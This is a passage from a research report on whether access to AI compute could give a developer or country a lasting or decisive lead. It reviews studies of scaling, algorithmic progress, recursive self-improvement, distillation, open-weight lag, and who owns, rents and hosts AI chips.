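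Fogelson and colleagues argue that, when errors are rare, a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its reducible loss. If so, the last column of the table also gives the approximate ratio between the two developers' error rates. After ten years, the poorer developer's model makes about seven times as many mistakes as the richer developer's, even though the gap in loss is less than half its peak.

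Suppose the leader's model makes one mistake in 1,000 steps and a cheaper rival makes seven. A buyer who checks every step will probably choose the cheaper model, because the success rates are close, at 99.9% and 99.3%. The difference is much larger for a long job done without supervision. If a single mistake ruins the job, the leader's model has an even chance of completing a job of about 690 steps, and the cheaper model has an even chance of completing one of about 99.

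Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison using the research organisation METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that both developers start level at GPT-4 and that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. With their constants, the horizons after ten years are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours. But the gap in success rates on tasks that take a person four hours narrows, from 87% against 41% after five years to 99.9% against 92% after ten. They call these stylised estimates, and METR's recent measurements show faster doubling, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact rate.

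Whether extra compute keeps improving results in a contest can depend on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can beat any human chess champion, so extra compute is no use for beating people at chess, but it still helps engines beat each other. In the usual model of win rates, a player of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* in *a*/(*a* + *b*) of their games. If a human champion has a strength of 1 and two engines have strengths of 1,000 and 7,000, both engines beat the human at least 99.9% of the time, but the stronger engine wins seven out of eight games against the weaker. In several games, strength has grown as a power of compute, so if two developers' compute grew at different rates, the gap in strength between their systems would keep widening until one of them approached perfect play.

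Reading a medical scan or translating a contract is bounded, because past some point the work is good enough. Some dangerous abilities are bounded too, because once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger. But success in trading, lawsuits and cyberattacks against an active defender depends on being better than the other side. In a winner-takes-all contest, such as bidding for a single government contract, a tiny advantage could let the leader win every time. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover this case.

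A decisive advantage, as this report uses the term, depends mostly on relative strength, so convergence on exam-like benchmarks is weak evidence that nobody could gain one. Deterrence may be an exception, because a state needs only enough weapons to make attacking it unacceptable, however far ahead its opponent is.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a competitor's compute only delays the competitor where performance is bounded, but could keep it behind indefinitely where performance is unbounded and valuable.

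### More workers of the same quality

The argument for convergence applies to how good AI models are. It fails for the number of copies that can work at once, which compute also determines.

Someone who only wants to use a model can soon afford one as good as those at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can pay one cent per million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Using the slowest of several estimated price trends, they assume that this budget runs a model nine times larger every year. The compute needed to train a model well grows with the square of its size. Once better algorithms are included, the effective training compute behind the user's model therefore grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. The conclusion assumes that someone sells the best models at close to what they cost to run, which a developer seeking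 power might refuse to do.

Using more compute on each task also has limited benefits. Fogelson and colleagues report that benchmark scores rise predictably as a model makes more attempts or reasons for longer, but with diminishing returns. Because the scores have a maximum, a developer with a small inference budget per task eventually catches up with a richer one. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when the richer developer uses its extra compute to do more tasks instead.

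If two firms run identical AI models and one has ten times as many chips, it has ten times as many artificial workers. Better algorithms don't change that ratio if both firms get them. In an economy like the one Restrepo models, where output is proportional to compute, the firm with more chips would also produce ten times as much. If competing firms' AI models became more similar in quality, the number of chips would matter more, because little else would distinguish the firms.

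How much extra AI copies are worth depends on the job. A mathematical proof needs to be found only once, and a thousand more copies may add nothing if they all make the same mistake. Extra copies are more useful for searching millions of programs for security flaws, because the work divides easily and there is always more of it. An attacker with more copies can also attack more targets and act faster. But the most important use for a lasting lead is probably research on AI itself.

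### When AI does the research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has once AI does about as much cognitive work as humans. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work.

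More research effort doesn't necessarily make a lead accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Better algorithms make better models, which speed up research, which produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, after one pass through this loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

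They estimate that improving algorithms by 1% adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% better algorithms. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the current increase, they spread the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points gained since February 2025, which gives 9% a point, below the threshold. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the increase per point has been rising.

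Even below 15%, the loop could hurt competitors. At 9%, each 1% improvement leads to another 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A company that kept these gains to itself could magnify whatever advantage it got from compute, though its competitors would benefit too if the gains leaked. Cunningham and colleagues think that if progress did accelerate, even small differences in technical skill could grow into large differences in power.

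In a second loop, a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips to build a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies. This loop doesn't need automated research, so it may be the more dependable way to sustain a lead, at least while investors and customers keep paying.

There is some evidence against a strong research loop at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at around $2,500 per 1% gain. Giving such agents a hundred times as much compute would have gained a company little. One optimisation problem is a narrow test, though, and better agents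 may not stall so early.

### Whether research can replace chips

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If better planning can make up for running fewer experiments, automated researchers could improve AI rapidly with a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, they would soon have to wait for more chips to test their ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If the elasticity is above one, the two are substitutes, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it is below one, such an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as they accumulate, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

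Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about whether compute can substitute for researchers from the same 27 yearly observations, depending on how they measured compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies in the data bought much more compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the price of each experiment had risen faster than pay, and the elasticity was about zero.

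Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. In their second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, because calculating compute prices differently lowers it from above one to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of automated research, doesn't settle the matter because it leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

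If research effort can replace experiments, a runaway lead is more plausible, as many discussions say, but it depends less on chips. A developer with fewer chips that automates research first might overtake one with more. If research effort can't replace experiments, the developer with the most chips has a more secure lead, but that lead grows only as fast as the developer can add hardware. Compute would still matter in the first case, because automated researchers run on chips too.

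Better algorithms may need large amounts of compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has brought a 1.5-fold gain a year at small scale but a 2.5-fold gain at the frontier. This weakens the assumption in *Meek Models* that everyone benefits equally. If these two figures replace the shared rate of 2.8, the gap peaks at 4.4 years instead of 3.3 and reaches 0.36 instead of 0.20, though it still closes eventually. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs only because they expected to have the compute for them. Under a lasting shortage, they might find methods that work better at small scale.

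### Outgrowing everyone else

If AI speeds up economic growth in general, a lead in AI could become a lead across the whole economy. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) asks whether the leading country could grow to produce more than 99% of world output. That country might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

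Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger country's lead grows. Suppose one country has an output of 2 and grows at 20% a year, another has an output of 1 and grows at 10%, and each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After four years their outputs are 10 and 1.7. Just before the end of the fifth year, the first country produces 99% of the total. An initial two-to-one lead is therefore enough for one country to end up with almost all output, provided that growth keeps accelerating for long enough.

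The example assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own size. If the smaller country could copy the larger one's technology, it would also grow faster. Trade would also spread the gains, and a leader that refused to trade would give up some of its own growth. According to a summary by Forethought, which published Davidson's analysis, he concludes that the leader could outgrow the world, but only if it tried hard to. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, which is a major omission for an argument about domination.

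A commenter in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects technology to spread much less once AI systems have replaced human researchers, who can leak secrets or be recruited as spies. The commenter argues that even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. An embargo would be a serious threat today because of the chokepoints in chipmaking. A country trying to outgrow the world would at first need supplies from other countries, which would have reason to stop selling once they saw what it was doing.

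## Statistical studies of compute and AI performance

If a developer leads because it has more chips, a competitor needs chips to catch up, but if it leads because of better methods, the competitor may only need to hire the right people or read the right papers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and methods using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that performance at the frontier comes mostly from compute, while the performance of small models depends much more on their developers' methods.

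### What the 809 models show

For each model, they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and an estimate of training compute. They calculated compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. They then fitted this equation:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder

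Here *y* is the score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and *C* is training compute. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can keep rising even though the score can't exceed 100%. The 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

The period term captures methods that the whole field adopted over time. The developer term captures any lasting advantage a single company has, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is whatever else distinguishes a model, such as extra training in one subject.

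How much a factor seems to explain depends on which other factors are already accounted for. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. Depending on the sample, the developer explained 14–34% and shared progress 3–10%, while 32–47% remained unexplained.

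These shares depend on how much each factor varied in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, but all the models were released within two and a half years, which gave shared methods little time to improve. The small share for shared progress is therefore not evidence that methods matter little over a decade.

Dividing any term by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. By this measure, shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. Microsoft and Nvidia, the most efficient developers, needed about 1/61 as much compute as small developers. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

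The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are all around tenfold, but the estimates are so imprecise that there might be no advantage. The evidence for secret sauce is strongest for companies that specialise in small models and weak for the companies whose lead matters most.

### The frontier result

The finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from two models, rather than from variation across many. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the first period (30.2%), and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest in the last (84.6%). Mertens and colleagues divided each model's score among the terms of their equation, and compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

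The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model with so much compute. By these estimates, the growth in training compute, about 5,000-fold, could account for the entire improvement.

Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute that a major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction.

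Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep dominating AI without better access to compute than its rivals. That access would not be enough by itself to secure a lasting lead at the frontier.

The frontier result depends heavily on the compute estimates. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's guesses about its size and data, which imply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^26, about a tenth as much, which would make the growth since Llama 2 about 470-fold. The result also depends on using the same slope for all models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope was 0.47 instead of 0.79. Combining these figures gives four estimates of how much compute contributed to the total rise of 2.5:

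| Growth in compute | Slope for all models | Slope for large models |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000-fold (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 470-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Compute could therefore account for between about half of the improvement and more than all of it. This check is crude because different compute estimates would also change the slopes.

Mertens and colleagues ran their own check, leaving out the models whose compute came from the website. Among the remaining models, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score, 73.2%, and compute still made the largest contribution. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. They probably counted all the model's weights, although it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama 2. At a slope of 0.79, that difference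 explains about a quarter of the improvement, and better methods and data would have to explain most of the rest.

The estimate of shared progress is not robust either. The same calculation gives 1.7-fold for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 51-fold for the larger half. In the full sample, all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods.

Several other limitations would remain even with perfect compute figures. Most of the 809 models are modified versions of 211 base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would. Developers also tend to use the most compute on methods and data they already trust, so some of the apparent effect of compute may be due to the quality of those methods and data. And a test with a maximum score can't show how far ahead a leader could get on tasks that have no maximum.

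Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use for inference. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. One of the ten was OpenAI's o1, which came out two months before GPT-4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scores 143 and GPT-4.5 scores 138. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) speculatively estimates that o1 used about a tenth as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

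### A better model from a smaller training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a clearer counterexample. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's, yet it scores 150 on the index. The estimate is speculative, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before.

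OpenAI reduced the compute it needed for training by changing how it divided compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns to do what users want, partly by trying problems and getting rewarded for correct answers. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, until new methods in late 2024 made post-training much more productive. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Models trained this way use more compute when they reason at length, so higher inference compute offsets part of the saving in training.

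GPT-5 shows that the largest training run need not produce the best model, but not that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A final training run can be cheap because the developer has already paid for the experiments that showed how to do it.

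The saving in compute may also be temporary. One estimate is that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and expanding it further would take as much compute as expanding pre-training used to. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year.

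### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because some count only changes to the model and its training, while others include better data or more efficient use of the hardware. Relaxing some standard assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

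The rate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal to a developer that is short of chips. Suppose it has a tenth of the compute the leader used for its current model, and can't get any more. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it will take about two years to match that model. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it will take less than seven months. Fast progress weakens the case for compute as a source of power, but only if the methods spread. If companies can keep them secret, the best methods could be worth more than a large stock of chips.

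A well-known estimate near the bottom of the range comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold each year and about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which innovations produced this gain.

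In one study, researchers started with a small modern language model, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together they reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding estimates for better data and other things they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale.

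Next, they trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. The gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew a lot. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gave these gains:

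| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7-fold |
| All the other innovations they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might have yielded only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would imply.

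This supports the case for compute, because a gain that appears only at large scale mainly benefits developers who can afford large training runs. A developer with few chips might not discover the gain at all, so a shortage of chips would also slow progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues add that some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from using the same invention with more compute. A modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because training runs get bigger, even if nobody improves the Transformer.

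The extrapolation to 2023 scale is very long, though. The study's largest model had 29 million weights, so small errors in the measured slopes would grow into large ones. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The study included no experiments on data, and its analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Innovations that depend on scale give large developers an advantage over small ones, but not over each other. Google published the Transformer, for example, so any developer with enough chips can use it.

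*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay by a writer who disclaims expertise, accepts most of this account. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correct balance of model size and training data, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Its main example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of cheaper hardware (6-fold), better algorithms (5-fold), engineering (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). These factors are guesses, but they show how easily one could mistake better data for better algorithms.

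Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of model design and training data separately by combining older and newer model designs with older and newer text datasets. Better data brought larger gains than better model designs between 2019 and 2025, although they caution against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. If data matters this much, the case for compute as a source of power is somewhat weaker, because anyone can download a good public dataset and a developer can also get training data from a competitor's model.

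### Why followers stay close

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

The four-month lag may be an underestimate. Eight points also separate GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also depends on the task. On a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly, it was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

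The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. An average lag from the first five months of 2026 may therefore already be out of date.

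All these lags are short given the differences in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined. Epoch AI considers three ways developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and learning from the leaders' models.

Companies with less compute probably have no advantage in inventing better methods. A shortage of chips encourages them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced notable innovations. But experiments need chips, and richer companies can pay researchers more. Google produced the Transformer and OpenAI produced the first reasoning model, and both have plenty of compute.

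Copying an AI advance is usually faster than inventing it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. Followers can better choose where to spend their effort once they know that something is possible. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models. Copying also takes compute, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

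Followers benefit most from learning from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can take little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works better for narrow skills than for broad ability. R1 scored 97% on a maths test and 72% on a test of graduate-level science, while its smallest distilled version scored 84% and 34%.

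Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. *Meek Models* calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, stays about ten months behind. If distillation reduced the tenfold gap to 2.5-fold, the lag would be about four months, which is fairly close to the observed lag. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody has measured the gain from distillation precisely, but it shows that compute can matter even when the lag is short.

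Imitation can bring a follower close to the leader but not ahead of it, and it depends on access to the leader's models. A leader could keep its best model for its own use or sell it only to selected customers, which would make distillation much harder. It would lose revenue, but it might accept the loss if the model was speeding up its own research. Followers could then stay a few months behind the best released model while falling further behind the best existing one.

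Open-weight models exist only because some companies choose to release them. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones. If other developers did the same, open-weight models would fall further behind the best closed ones, even if developers competed as closely as they do now.

For people who want to use AI rather than build it, being a few months behind the leader may hardly matter. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that, for many routine tasks, cheaper models are good enough and can cost up to 50 times less. But anyone who wanted to run as many copies as the leader would still need as many chips.

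## Who makes, owns and uses the chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Google owned roughly a quarter of it. OpenAI owned almost none but probably used more than any other AI developer.

Many published figures on who has compute come from Epoch AI data. The bank MUFG's note *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) and the US Federal Reserve (2026) both use this data, so their agreement with Epoch AI is not independent confirmation.

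### Counting chips

Chip companies rarely publish exactly how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes reported revenue ($102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025), splits it among chip models and divides by estimated prices. It is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. For most chips, the true number could be higher or lower than the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

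Working out who owns the chips requires further estimates. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one spends. Epoch AI takes each customer's share from financial analysts and adjusts it to fit Nvidia's statements and the customer's total investment. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

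Estimates of how much compute a company uses start from electricity where possible. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. This estimate is fairly reliable, because a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

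The estimates for other developers mostly rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year might explain the difference. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to frontier AI. It describes its assumption about Meta as "vibe-sy" and puts DeepMind's share of Google's compute at between a third and two-thirds.

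### Owners and users

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gave lower figures for the same rise, from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the level is uncertain by several percentage points.

Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these come from its own TPUs, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. Meta owns about a tenth of the world total, which leaves around 35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Measured by the sum of squared market shares, the usual method, ownership is about as concentrated as it would be with seven to nine equal owners, depending on how those three divide the 35%.

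The ranking of users is different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column divides them by 16 million, a rough figure for the chips then running:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
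| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

The total used to calculate the share is smaller than the 20 million chips sold because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which gives 16 million running chips. With a delay of two quarters, the total would be 12 million and the five developers' share would be 51%. Dividing by all the chips sold would give 31%, but that would include chips that may not have been installed yet.

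Most of the rest probably went to smaller AI developers, people running open-weight models, and systems that have little to do with chatbots. Meta and Google use large models to choose which posts and adverts people see, and other companies use AI chips for biology or for generating video. Many of the 20 million H100-equivalents are used to rank adverts, so it would be wrong to count them all as artificial workers.

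Owners could put those chips to other uses, though. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used a little under half of them. If Google had given DeepMind all of them, DeepMind would have had nearly twice as much compute as OpenAI. This would have been expensive, because Google would have had to turn away its cloud customers and degrade the advertising business that pays for the chips. But OpenAI has no such reserve, and counting only current use leaves out Google's.

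### Renting from competitors

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Two of the three largest users therefore depend on other companies to keep supplying them. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft in turn gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again.

Anthropic shows how much an AI company can depend on the owner of the chips it rents. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Amazon's Trainium chips made up 52% of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured in power, at the end of 2025. Amazon could therefore have cut off at least half of Anthropic's compute, even though it owned a smaller share of the world's compute than Google did. But Anthropic was using roughly 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed, and Amazon would have struggled to find another customer that large. A cutoff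 would still have hurt Anthropic more, because it would have lost much of its ability to serve customers and train models, while Amazon would have lost revenue in one of its businesses.

Many of these companies also compete with the customers who rent their compute. Google rents compute to Anthropic and has agreed to rent some to Meta. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby. Google, the world's largest owner of compute, has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, a much smaller owner, for $920 million a month from October 2026.

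These deals are evidence that owners currently prefer collecting rent to withholding chips from competitors. Owners might stop renting to a competitor if it pulled far ahead, or if they came to value the chips more for their own research than for the rent. How soon they could stop depends on the lease. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and five years is typical in the industry, but SpaceX can end the Colossus lease with 90 days' notice.

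A tenant that lost its chips would need to find others. The five main chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Colossus 1 has about 280,000, less than six days of that output, and OpenAI's whole fleet equalled only about five weeks of it. Chipmakers could produce replacements for either quite quickly, but most new chips already have buyers, and the tenant would also need buildings and power. A landlord's threat is therefore much stronger when the market is sold out than when there is spare capacity.

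### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI, clusters located in the United States provided 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and those in China provided 15%. These are the usual figures for comparing countries, and they come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve warns that the Chinese data cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

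Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The earlier estimate for China was 15%, but the newer one is based on customs records and Chinese production instead of lists of known clusters, so the two figures are not comparable enough to show a decline.

Chinese companies own even less, just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the share to between 8% and 9%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but counts gigawatts, and puts China at around 11%. The share is higher in gigawatts because chips in China do less computation per watt.

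| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5%, or 8–9% with smuggled chips |

The first two American figures cover chips on US soil, while the third covers only the five hyperscalers, which also build data centres abroad. American companies as a whole own more than 71%.

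Nobody has a good figure for the share of compute that China uses, but it must be higher than the share it owns, because Chinese companies have rented large amounts of compute in other countries, which was generally legal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Biden administration proposed worldwide limits on chip exports, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. For comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Washington has since begun requiring licences for chip sales to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The requirement limits new capacity in those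 countries.

Most countries have little compute of any kind. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites University of Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI. More than 150 countries have none, and Africa and South America have almost none. According to more recent Oxford figures in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, American companies have 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

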